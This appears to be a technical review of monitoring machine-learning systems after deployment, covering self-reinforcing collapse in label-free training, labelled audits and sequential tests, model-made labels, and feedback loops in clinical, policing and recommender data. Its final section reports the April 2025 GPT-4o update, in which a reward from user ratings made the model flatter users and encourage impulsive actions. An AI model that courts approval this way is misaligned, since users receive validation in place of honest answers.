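Ding offers an explanation for the effect of the number of problems. Take one problem with two possible answers, plus and minus, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability that the model answers plus. The model answers three times. A plus sample earns the reward unless both other samples are minus, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. A minus sample earns it unless both others are plus, which has probability $p^2$. Rewarding a plus raises the score *z* in proportion to 1 − *p*, and rewarding a minus lowers it in proportion to *p*. The average push on *z* is therefore

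$$F(z) = p(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] - (1-p)\,p\left[1-p^2\right] = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is positive when plus is already the more likely answer and negative when minus is, so the more likely answer becomes even more likely. The push is strongest at *z* = ±1.32, where the model gives that answer a probability of 79%, and fades as the probability approaches 100%.

Now take *N* problems, half leaning toward plus and half toward minus, all with scores of size *a*. Each problem has its own adjustable parameter $u_i$, and they all share a parameter *v*:

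$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The shared parameter represents anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a liking for a particular number, and the coupling λ says how strongly it does so. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/*N* of the training signal. With learning rate η, confidence therefore grows as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a).$$

While the two halves balance, their pushes on *v* cancel. Suppose that chance moves every score slightly toward plus, by an amount *w*. The plus half now pushes with strength *F*(*a* + *w*) and the minus half pushes back with *F*(*a* − *w*). The average of the two pushes is about *F*′(*a*)*w*, where *F*′ is the slope of *F*, so

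$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w.$$

The coupling appears squared because it scales both the push on *v* and the effect of *v* on the scores. The number of problems does not appear, since the shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. The shift grows as long as *F*′ is positive, which means until the problems reach a confidence of 1.32. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating up to that point gives the amplification, the logarithm of the factor by which the shift has grown:

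$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F(1.32)}{F(a)}.$$

A larger training set slows the growth of confidence on each problem, which gives the shared shift more time to grow. For example, an initial confidence of 0.5 makes the model 62% sure of each answer. *F*(0.5) is then 0.0576, the maximum of *F* is 0.0962, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.514. If the coupling is 0.1, Λ is about 0.51 with 100 problems, and the shift grows by a factor of 1.7. With 1,000 problems, Λ is 5.1 and the factor is about 170. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in near Λ = 2.6, a growth factor of about 14, and the fitted critical size for this coupling and confidence was 536 problems.

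That number looks close to the range between 128 and 512 where Qwen3-1.7B-Base became unstable, but Ding chose the coupling for the simulation and did not measure it in a language model. The model explains why a threshold exists but does not predict where it is. The simulated effect of the number of samples per problem also doesn't match the experiments. In the simulations, going from three samples to sixteen raised the critical size from about 550 to 1,557, which should make training safer. In the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, sixteen samples led to collapse sooner than eight.

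### The outcome is decided early

In the simulations, the majority answer is initially correct for 80% of the problems. When a run collapses, the self-assessed reward reaches 0.999 and accuracy falls to 50%, because every problem ends up with the same answer. Near the critical size, runs with identical settings may or may not collapse, depending only on which problems and samples are drawn. This random variation determines the outcome within roughly the first 100 of 300 passes through the data, while the model's confidence in its answers is still low. After that, its confidence is too high for a shift shared across problems to grow, and the balance between the two answers stops changing.

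With the 584 problems in Ding's example and 32 problems per update, 100 passes take about 1,800 updates. A monitor could track the balance of answers during that time without labels, but a small imbalance would be ambiguous because near the threshold some runs collapse fully, some partly and some not at all. Waiting until the balance settled would resolve the ambiguity, but most of the chance to intervene would be gone. The 100 passes are specific to the simulation, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within about four.

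A forecast before training would avoid this problem, and Ding tried one on a small Transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. The network read six digits and decided whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding used the initial network and unlabelled inputs to measure how far an update on one problem changed the scores of the others, then put these values into the simulation to predict each run's risk of collapse.

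Over 924 runs, the predictions ranked the risk of collapse well. In a random pair of one collapsed run and one stable run, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk about 87% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.87). But the predictions were too low on average, with a mean risk of 46% when 71% of the runs collapsed. For one network the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. When Ding reduced the forecasts to a yes or no for each network and training-set size, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse.

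Much of the forecast's good ranking came from cases that were easy to tell apart. Ding built some networks so that no shared direction could move all their answers together, and none of their 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared direction to the same networks, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but they make the forecast look more useful than it would be to an operator with an ordinary network.

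One reason for the underestimates is that the network changes as it learns. When a network that generalises becomes more confident in one answer, it also becomes more confident in others, which protects against collapse by shortening the unstable period. In one case, the strength of this protection fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass, while the harmful coupling only halved. A measurement taken before training misses this change, and repeating it after the outcome has been decided is too late to help.

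### Balanced answers at chance accuracy

Like Liang and colleagues, Ding added a bonus for high pooled entropy to the training objective. When the bonus weight was above about 0.5, no simulated run collapsed and accuracy stayed near its initial level.

The small Transformer started with 82% accuracy. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs ended with the network giving almost every input the same answer, but none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more did. In those 24 runs, the answers stayed split at about 55% to 45% on average and the network was highly confident in them, but accuracy still fell to about 50%, which is chance. The network had settled on an arbitrary rule for dividing the inputs, and no simple feature of the digits matched that rule more than 58% of the time.

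The bonus blocks only the direction that moves every answer the same way. A network has other directions that move many answers at once, some toward plus and others toward minus, without changing the overall balance. Once the bonus had suppressed the uniform shift, one of these other directions grew instead.

Both entropies and a count of predicted labels would look normal in such a network, so a balanced output distribution does not prove that a model is still solving its task. Comparing the network with a frozen reference model would have exposed the failure, because the new rule had little to do with the network's original predictions and would have differed from them on roughly half the inputs.

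## Comparison with freshly labelled samples

Disagreement with a frozen reference model shows that a system has changed, but the change may be an improvement. To learn whether the system is getting worse, the operator needs correct labels. In a labelled audit, people label a random sample of recent inputs without seeing the model's predictions, and the operator counts how often the model was wrong. Methods that work without labels can flag a possible decline, but *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that they cannot measure its size.

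Few operators plan for such checks, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The main obstacle it describes is that true labels are often delayed, expensive or unavailable.

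### Error, overconfidence and sample size

An audit measures the confidence gap as well as the error rate. The gap is the model's average confidence in its chosen labels minus its accuracy. A model that is 92% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of two points. If updates raise its confidence to 98% before its accuracy changes, the gap grows to eight points. A similar gap separated Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run from their true-answer run. But Tent raises confidence even when it is working well, so a wider gap is a reason to audit more often but not yet evidence of harm.

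The number of labels needed depends mostly on the size of the fall that the operator wants to detect. Suppose error was $e_0$ before deployment and the audit should detect a rise to $e_1$. The usual approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}}{e_1-e_0}\right)^2.$$

A one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm in 5% of audits of a healthy system, has $z_\alpha = 1.645$. Detecting the rise in errors in 80% of audits (80% power) means $z_\beta = 0.842$. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 252 labels. In a sample of 250, the operator would expect 25 errors from the healthy model and 37 or 38 from the degraded one, and raise the alarm at about 33.

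Smaller falls take many more labels to detect. A fall from 90% to 88% takes about 1,500, and a fall to 89% takes about 5,700. An audit of practical size will therefore usually miss drift that has just begun. The formula also applies only if the original 90% is known exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a second sample of equal size, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 540 labels in each sample.

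Accuracy on rare classes is even harder to measure. If a class makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample needs about 25,000 inputs to include 250 from that class. Overall accuracy is no substitute for measuring the class separately, because a fall from 90% to 85% on that class alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide a decline in particular groups of patients in the same way.

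### How long the answer takes

Suppose the operator takes a sample every 1,000 updates, and labelling it takes as long as 400 updates. If accuracy falls to 85% at update 5,200, the next sample comes at update 6,000 and its result at update 6,400, a detection delay of 1,200 updates. If the fall comes at a random point between samples, the average wait for the next sample is 500 updates, so the average delay is 900. An audit with 80% power misses one such fall in five, and waiting for a later audit to catch it adds 250 updates to the average delay.

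Auditing every 500 updates instead would cut the average delay from 1,150 to 775 updates and double the labelling cost. Labelling would still take 400 updates, during which an adapting model keeps changing, so the result describes an earlier version of the model. If the operator spreads the 250 inputs over the whole interval, the result is an average over many versions and may not show a failure in the last few.

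Tent collapsed on the foggy photographs within a few hundred batches, so this audit would only confirm the failure afterwards. The audit is better suited to slower drift, such as the gradual decline of ETA. It also suits generative models, where the operator can finish an audit before the outputs enter the next training set.

### Old test set or new sample

A fixed test set is cheaper because people label it only once. It also allows a more sensitive comparison, since both versions of the model are tested on the same items. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 fixed images right. The new one gets 30 of those wrong but corrects five earlier mistakes, so it scores 875. Among the 35 images whose result changed, losses outnumber gains by 25, which is more than four standard errors from an even split. With two separate random samples of 1,000, the same fall of 2.5 percentage points would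 be only 1.8 standard errors.

A fixed test set measures performance only on the kinds of inputs available when it was collected. A classifier that adapts to fog may misclassify foggy pictures while keeping its score on a test set of clear ones. Similarly, a hospital's test set contains no images from a scanner bought after the set was collected. If the test images leak into the data used for updates, the model can learn them, and its score is then little evidence of how it performs on other images.

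The two audits are more useful together. If accuracy falls on the fixed set, the model has changed, because the images are the same. If accuracy is steady on the fixed set but falling on fresh samples, either the inputs have become harder or the model is drifting only on the new ones. Running the frozen reference model on the same fresh samples helps to distinguish these explanations. If its accuracy falls by as much, harder inputs are the more likely cause.

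Fresh labels can reveal that the data have changed since a system was fine-tuned. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) describes a system that reuses stored answers for similar customer-service questions. Its developers fine-tune it on borderline matches, labelled by whether the stored answer would have been correct. For one company, the stored answer was correct in 1.01% of these matches, but that share later changed and the fine-tuned system failed.

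The study applied two monitors to the share of correct matches in 1,106 later examples. The first tested eight successive chunks and flagged the fifth. The second processed one label at a time and raised an alarm at example 664, roughly 27 labels before the fifth chunk was complete. Neither monitor raised an alarm on a second company's data. That is encouraging, but one dataset without an alarm is far too little to estimate a false-alarm rate.

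### Choosing what to label

An operator can use fewer labels by concentrating them where errors are likely, for example on inputs where the adapted model and the frozen reference model disagree. However, the raw error rate in such a sample overstates the adapted model's overall error. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of inputs, and the adapted model is wrong on 40% of these and 2% of the rest. Its overall error is 5.8%, but if half of the labels go to inputs where the models disagree, the raw error in the sample will be about 21%.

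The correction is to weight each label by how under- or over-represented its input is. If $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing an input at random, $q(x)$ is the chance under the chosen scheme and $z$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Disputed inputs get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which brings the expected estimate back to 5.8%. In this example, 250 labels chosen this way give as precise an estimate as about 370 random ones.

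The weights can make the estimate unreliable when the scheme samples part of the traffic very rarely. If only 2% of the labels went to undisputed inputs, each of those labels would have a weight of 45. With 250 labels in total, a single error among the undisputed inputs would raise the estimate by 18 percentage points.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, limit this problem by dividing the traffic into groups. They give each group labels in proportion to its size and favour likely errors only within a group. The table shows how many random labels each chosen label was worth. Values below one mean random sampling would have been better.

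| Data | Error rate | Labels | Aimed sampling | Aimed sampling within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary system | 0.44% | 500 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer records | 2.46% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits, smaller dataset | 3.78% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The gains are large where errors are rare. A random sample of 500 from the proprietary system would contain about two errors, too few to estimate the error rate well. But Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested models that were not changing, and they guided the sampling with the models' own scores, such as uncertainty. A system in self-reinforcing drift becomes confident in its mistakes, so sampling based on its uncertainty would select fewer and fewer of them for labelling. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, provided every input kept some chance of selection,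 but it would become erratic because the few errors in the sample would carry very large weights. Scores from the frozen model avoid this feedback, and labelling some inputs purely at random limits the damage if those scores are also poor.

Rare classes are similarly difficult to sample. If an operator labels only the images that the model classifies as tumours, they will find false alarms but not the tumours that the model classifies as normal. As the model uses the tumour label less often, the operator finds fewer tumours, even though the model is missing more of them.

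### A test that allows continuous checking

Regular audits leave the operator with a statistical problem, because an ordinary 5% test repeated often enough will eventually raise a false alarm on a healthy system. Podkopaev and Ramdas solve it with a confidence sequence, a running confidence interval that stays valid however often one looks at it. Their test has three ingredients:

- an upper bound $U_0$ on the model's original error, calculated once from labelled data collected before deployment;
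- a lower confidence sequence $L_t$ on its average error since deployment, recalculated as labels arrive;
- the operator's tolerance ε.

The alarm goes off as soon as

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon.$$

If the upper bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, and the confidence sequence has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the data keep changing, as long as successive examples are independent. Labels that arrive late or in batches delay the alarm but don't affect the guarantee. The labels may not be a fair check, however, if the system's decisions altered the outcomes they record.

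In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas set a tolerance of five points and used 1,000 labelled examples to calculate an upper bound on the original error, which was about 2.5 points above the measured error. For a model with a measured error of 10%, the test's alarm line would then be 17.5%. If the true original error is also 10%, a deployed error of 16% or 17% exceeds the tolerance and is already harmful, but it is below the alarm line, so the test can flag it only by mistake. Four times as many original labels would roughly halve the 2.5-point gap between the point where error becomes harmful and the alarm line.

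Above the line, the wait depends on how far above it the error is. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximation for a system that is already failing when monitoring starts:

$$\tau \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\Delta - \psi(\lambda)\,v}, \qquad \psi(\lambda) = -\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda.$$

Here δ is the permitted chance that the lower confidence sequence fails, Δ is the distance between the true error and the alarm line, *v* is the variance of a single result, and λ is a tuning parameter between zero and one. With δ at 5%, one label per step and the best possible λ, an error of 25% triggers the alarm after about 250 labels, and an error of 20% triggers it after about 1,700. Both waits would be longer if the system had performed well for a long time before the failure.

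The test ignores changes that look dramatic but do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran it on handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion, checking for a 10% rise in error. Moving the digits within the frame was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find shifted digits easier to read than blurred ones or ones with a zigzag line across them.

The same test works for any measure of loss with a fixed range, so it can also monitor overconfidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest the Brier score, one version of which is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This score responds weakly to a uniform rise in confidence. If a model with 90% accuracy goes from 90% to 99% confidence on every input, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows from zero to nine points, but its Brier score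 rises only from 0.090 to 0.098. An operator who wants an early sign of overconfidence would do better to monitor the gap, which also has a fixed range.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error instead of the average since deployment, and they do not require independent examples. Their method imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above a limit. After each label, the wealth is multiplied by

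$$1 + \lambda(z - \text{limit}),$$

where *z* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and λ is now the size of the bet. With a limit of 10% and a bet of 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, these average out to 1, so the gambler has no way to get rich except luck. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 10, which happens with a probability of at most 10% while the error stays within the limit. At an error rate of 30%, it takes about 15 labels on average growth, and at 20% about 84.

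A long record of low error also delays this test. Under the betting rule that Timans and colleagues use, the gambler stakes nothing while the observed average error is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the error rate jumps to 30% after 1,000 labels at 5%. The average then takes about 250 more labels to reach the limit, and betting starts only after that. If the average covers just the last 50 labels, it reaches the limit after about ten. Timans and colleagues warn that such short windows also make false alarms more likely when the few retained labels are misleading.

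### Adding labels made by a model

Since human labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs plentiful, it is tempting to let another model do most of the labelling. Prediction-powered monitoring, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this and uses a few true labels to correct the result. At each step, it has *n* inputs with true labels $y_i$ and *N* further inputs without them. The labelling model supplies a label $\tilde y$ for every input. If $\ell$ is the loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) and *f* is the deployed model, the estimated error is

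$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) - \eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the error calculated from the model-made labels. The second measures how far this error is from the true error on inputs whose true labels are known. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the labelling model. When η is zero, the estimate uses only the true labels.

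Suppose η is 1 and the error measured with model-made labels is 8% on 1,500 inputs. On 100 other inputs, the error is 9% with model-made labels and 14% with true labels. The estimate is 8 + 14 − 9 = 13%. It is right on average however bad the labelling model is, because the two model-made terms have the same expected value and so cancel on average. If the labelling model is good, the estimate also varies less than one based on the 100 true labels alone. The method then computes bounds and raises an alarm as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

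In the main experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The table shows the step when the average error passed the tolerance and the approximate steps when the alarms went off.

| Task | Tolerance passed | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, with model-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model answering questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

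The detection delay fell from 200 steps to 160 for the images and from 250 to 220 for the language model. A better labelling model, GPT-4.1, helped more, and the alarm on the language model then came at about step 450 on average. These improvements are useful but small for 15 extra labels per step. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

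The bounds partly explain the modest gain. With η at 1, the estimate from a single step can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, so the method has to shrink it to a third before applying bounds designed for values from 0 to 1. This also shrinks the distance to the alarm line. In the earlier example, where an error of 25% took about 250 labels to detect, the corresponding approximation gives about 143 steps with a labelling model that is never wrong, so even sixteen correct labels per step would not halve the wait. With a weak labelling model, the reduction in variance may not make up for the shrinking, in which case the alarm comes later than with true labels alone.

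### When the labelling model drifts

The correction protects the estimate from drift in the labelling model only while new true labels keep arriving. Suppose the labelling model starts making the same mistakes as the deployed model, so that its labels give an error of 2% on both the 1,500 inputs and the 100. With fresh true labels, the estimate is 2 + (14 − 2) = 14%, which is still sound. But an operator who had stopped labelling and kept the old correction of 14 − 9 = 5 points would report 2 + 5 = 7%, half the true error.

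Zhang and colleagues also consider a system that gets true labels only every *k*-th step. At the other steps, they use the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues, so the guarantee also depends on that method's assumptions.

With fresh labels, drift in the labelling model costs time instead of accuracy. The weight that minimises the variance is

$$\eta^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,\tilde u)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde u)},$$

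where *u* is the loss according to the true label and $\tilde u$ the loss according to the model-made one. When the model-made labels no longer show where the deployed model is wrong, the covariance falls to zero and so does the weight. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps. With an inaccurate labelling model, this adaptive version performed about as well as true labels alone, whereas a fixed weight of 1 could do worse. Shorter windows coped better with sudden changes and longer ones with gradual changes. The adaptive weight therefore removes most of the penalty for a bad labelling model, but it cannot recover the lost speed.

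An operator might also let the deployed model label its own inputs. This adds nothing to a simple error count, because the model's top prediction always matches its own label and the error is always zero. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss that depends on confidence, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone. But their deployed model did not adapt. Entropy minimisation would push the self-assigned loss toward zero on every input, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the benefit would disappear in the kind of system that needs monitoring.

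*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) uses an auxiliary model that directly predicts the deployed model's errors and is updated with each new true label. This should help it keep up with new kinds of error, but the deployed model again stayed fixed in the experiments. A deployed model that adapts could change faster than the auxiliary model can learn from infrequent true labels.

None of these corrections works if the supposedly true labels also come from a model, as they do when a language model judges another model's answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that changing the judge can change the scores even when the answers are identical. Stronger judges were less biased toward longer answers and answers in a particular position, but some bias remained. Asking a judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated. An operator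 who replaces the judge should therefore have the old and new versions score the same stored answers, and have people label some of them, before treating a change in the score as drift.

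## When the system influences the labels it is checked against

A labelled audit works only if people produce the labels independently of the system. Operators often take labels from records their organisation already keeps, such as diagnoses, arrests, repaid loans and films watched. If the system's advice affected what happened or what people recorded, those labels partly repeat the system's predictions. The records also have gaps. For example, a bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it made the loan. Either problem can make the audit results look good while the system gets worse.

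### Accepted mistakes become labels

Suppose a system flags patients who may have a disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have it, and the system flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy ones. It is right about 890 patients, or 89%. Clinicians accept some of the false alarms and enter the disease in those patients' records. An auditor who treats the records as true labels then counts every accepted false alarm as a correct prediction. If the system misses *M* cases, raises *F* false alarms among *n* patients, and clinicians accept a share *a* of those false alarms, then

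$$\text{measured accuracy} = 1-\frac{M+(1-a)F}{n}.$$

(This assumes that clinicians eventually diagnose the cases that the system missed.)

| Period | False alarms | Share accepted | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clinicians see the output | 90 | 0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| First year of use | 90 | 50% | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| After retraining on the records | 135 | 80% | 84.5% | 95.3% |

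Measured accuracy rises in the last row because clinicians have come to trust the system more. If they had kept accepting only half of the false alarms, measured accuracy would have fallen to 91.3%, a drop only half as large as the true one. If they accepted all of them, measured accuracy would be 98% no matter how many healthy patients the system flagged.

In this example the records are wrong, and a second doctor could correct them. The problem is harder when the record is right but the system changed the outcome. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a very ill patient who a model wrongly predicts will die. The doctors believe the model and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. Rereading the chart would not expose the error, because nobody knows whether treatment would have worked.

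A good model can also look bad because it influences outcomes. If a correct warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the record shows a predicted death that never happened. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) examines how this affects retraining. When a new risk score replaces one that was already guiding treatment, its probabilities no longer match the real risks. For example, a model might learn that a dangerous condition is fairly safe because the old score ensured that patients who had it got treatment.

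### Retraining on intensive care records

Adam and colleagues simulated the loop with records of about 31,000 intensive care stays in Boston between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who survived, the simulation changed the label to "died" with a probability representing clinicians' trust in the model. The model then retrained on the altered labels, while the researchers tested it on unaltered ones.

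In one experiment, a simple model started with a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning it predicted death for a fifth of the patients who survived. After each update, the researchers reset its alarm threshold to keep that rate at 20% on the accumulated records. The rate on clean test data still kept rising, but the area under the curve (AUC), which measures only ranking, stayed stable because the updates moved the threshold relative to the patients' scores without changing their order much. An operator who monitored AUC alone would have missed the problem even with perfect labels. But when the researchers updated another type of model on the records in chronological order, its AUC fell below that of a model that had not changed since 1997.

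Refitting the model each year on the previous year's records was one of the worst ways to choose training data when the labels were contaminated. Earlier research had recommended this method because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its false-positive rate rose, with that rate measured on the original, uncontaminated training records. This slowed the damage for one tree-based model, XGBoost, but not for another, a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose as the model was updated, which lowered its false-positive rate on the old records, so the simulated clinicians trusted it more. Even a test set that the model has not contaminated can therefore give false reassurance if it is old.

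In a second simulation, reported in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) assumed that every false alarm becomes a positive label. A four-layer neural network eventually did better than a simpler model when the labels were clean, but it deteriorated much faster when the labels were contaminated and the false-positive rate was 20%. A developer who compared the two on clean data could therefore choose the model more vulnerable to this feedback loop.

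They also tried to find individual contaminated labels with three methods for detecting suspicious training examples. On an income dataset, all three methods found randomly altered labels better than chance, but labels altered by the loop were harder to find. On a credit dataset, none of the methods beat chance at finding the loop's labels. This makes sense, because a label that agrees with the model's prediction is unlikely to look suspicious.

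These experiments use real patients' records, but the researchers chose how much influence the model had. For evidence from a live system, Adam and colleagues cite Malik's 2020 analysis of Zestimate, the house-price estimate on the property website Zillow. Malik found that Zestimate amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after overestimates. The analysis used existing data rather than an experiment, but real buyers and sellers were using the system.

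### Growing agreement as an alarm

An operator can look for contaminated labels by tracking the share of patients recorded as ill whom the model flagged. Each accepted false alarm raises this share because it adds a patient who is both recorded as ill and flagged. In the example above, the share starts at 80%, rises to 86% in the first year of use, and reaches 90% after retraining, although the model still finds only 80 of the 100 patients who are really ill.

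In their 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues propose testing whether this share has risen significantly since deployment. They tried the test with XGBoost and a fixed threshold. The table shows how many new patients the test needed to detect the loop and the actual false-positive rate at that point.

| Initial false-positive rate | Training patients | New patients needed | False-positive rate at detection |
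|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

With 1,000 training patients, the test detected the loop before the model had become noticeably worse. This early warning is possible because the labels change as soon as clinicians accept false alarms, while the model changes only as those labels build up in its training data. With 100 training patients, the model changed so quickly that its false-positive rate had more than doubled by the time the test detected the loop.

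The table includes no runs without a loop, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Agreement can also grow for good reasons. The retrained model may have improved, or a correct flag may have led a clinician to a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed. Growth in agreement is a warning sign when independent labels do not explain it.

The test also needs a baseline from a time when the model had no influence. Hospitals can get one from a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that clinicians do not see. As Adam and colleagues pointed out in 2022, a silent trial cannot reveal the feedback loop, because the hidden predictions do not influence anyone.

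### Finding crime only where the police go

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols. Officers then discover incidents where they patrol, and those incidents go into the data for the next decision. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this with two areas and one officer. Each day the officer goes to an area with a probability equal to its share of recorded incidents. If a visit to area A leads to a discovery with probability $\lambda_A$, and a share *x* of visits go there, its expected share of new records is

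$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A+(1-x)\lambda_B}.$$

If the discovery rate is 11% in area A and 10% in area B, equal patrols produce 52.4% of new records in A, which is the correct share. If patrols then follow that share, A supplies 54.8% of new records, because the difference in crime now affects both where patrols go and how much they find. Old records slow this process, but Ensign and colleagues prove that every patrol eventually goes to A. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split is random and depends on how many incidents each had on record at the start.

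They also ran a simulation with data from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379. Estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation eventually sent it 100%. Then every incident that officers discover is in the district where the software predicted it, so an audit based on discoveries would give the software a perfect score.

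Residents' reports offer a partial check because they do not depend on where the software sends patrols. In the Oakland example, a large gap between a district's share of reports and its share of patrols would be a warning. Including these reports in the training data reduced the error in the simulation but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime, so the gap could result from differences in who calls the police.

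Their remedy is to discard recorded incidents in proportion to how often officers visit the area. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but one gets 90% of the patrols and therefore nine of every ten recorded incidents. Discarding 90% of its incidents and 10% of the other area's leaves, on average, 0.9 from each. An operator could also monitor the system by comparing each area's corrected share of incidents with its raw share, to see how much of the apparent difference came from the patrols. The correction stops working once an area gets no patrols, because it then has no recorded incidents to correct. All these results come from theory and simulation, not from a police force's experience with the software.

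### Recommenders and their own audience

Recommenders have a similar problem, since people choose mostly from what they see, and developers test the next version on those choices. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with several kinds of recommender. The tenth item in a list had to look 6.3 times as attractive as the first for a user to choose it instead.

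To measure narrowing, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. People with similar tastes overlap anyway, so they compared this overlap with what the same users would have had under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When the recommenders retrained after every round, the overlap kept growing for all of them except one that made random suggestions, without a corresponding benefit to users. Users who benefited less from their choices generally had more overlap with the user most similar to them.

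The operator of a real service can't use this measure as it stands, because working out the ideal recommendations requires knowing what people truly want. Ordinary accuracy tests can't replace it because, as Chaney and colleagues point out, tests on past choices favour recommenders similar to the one that shaped those choices. A new version could therefore score well by continuing the same narrowing.

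*T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, recreates the experiment with both single and repeated training. It too uses simulated users, and Mullett's film recommender was also a simulation, so none of this work shows how much live recommenders narrow what people consume.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers also train on user feedback. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

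Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began returning to the previous version on Monday.

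The user trial was a weak check on this update. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. The expert testers used a different standard and had doubts before the release, so their doubts were an early warning. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

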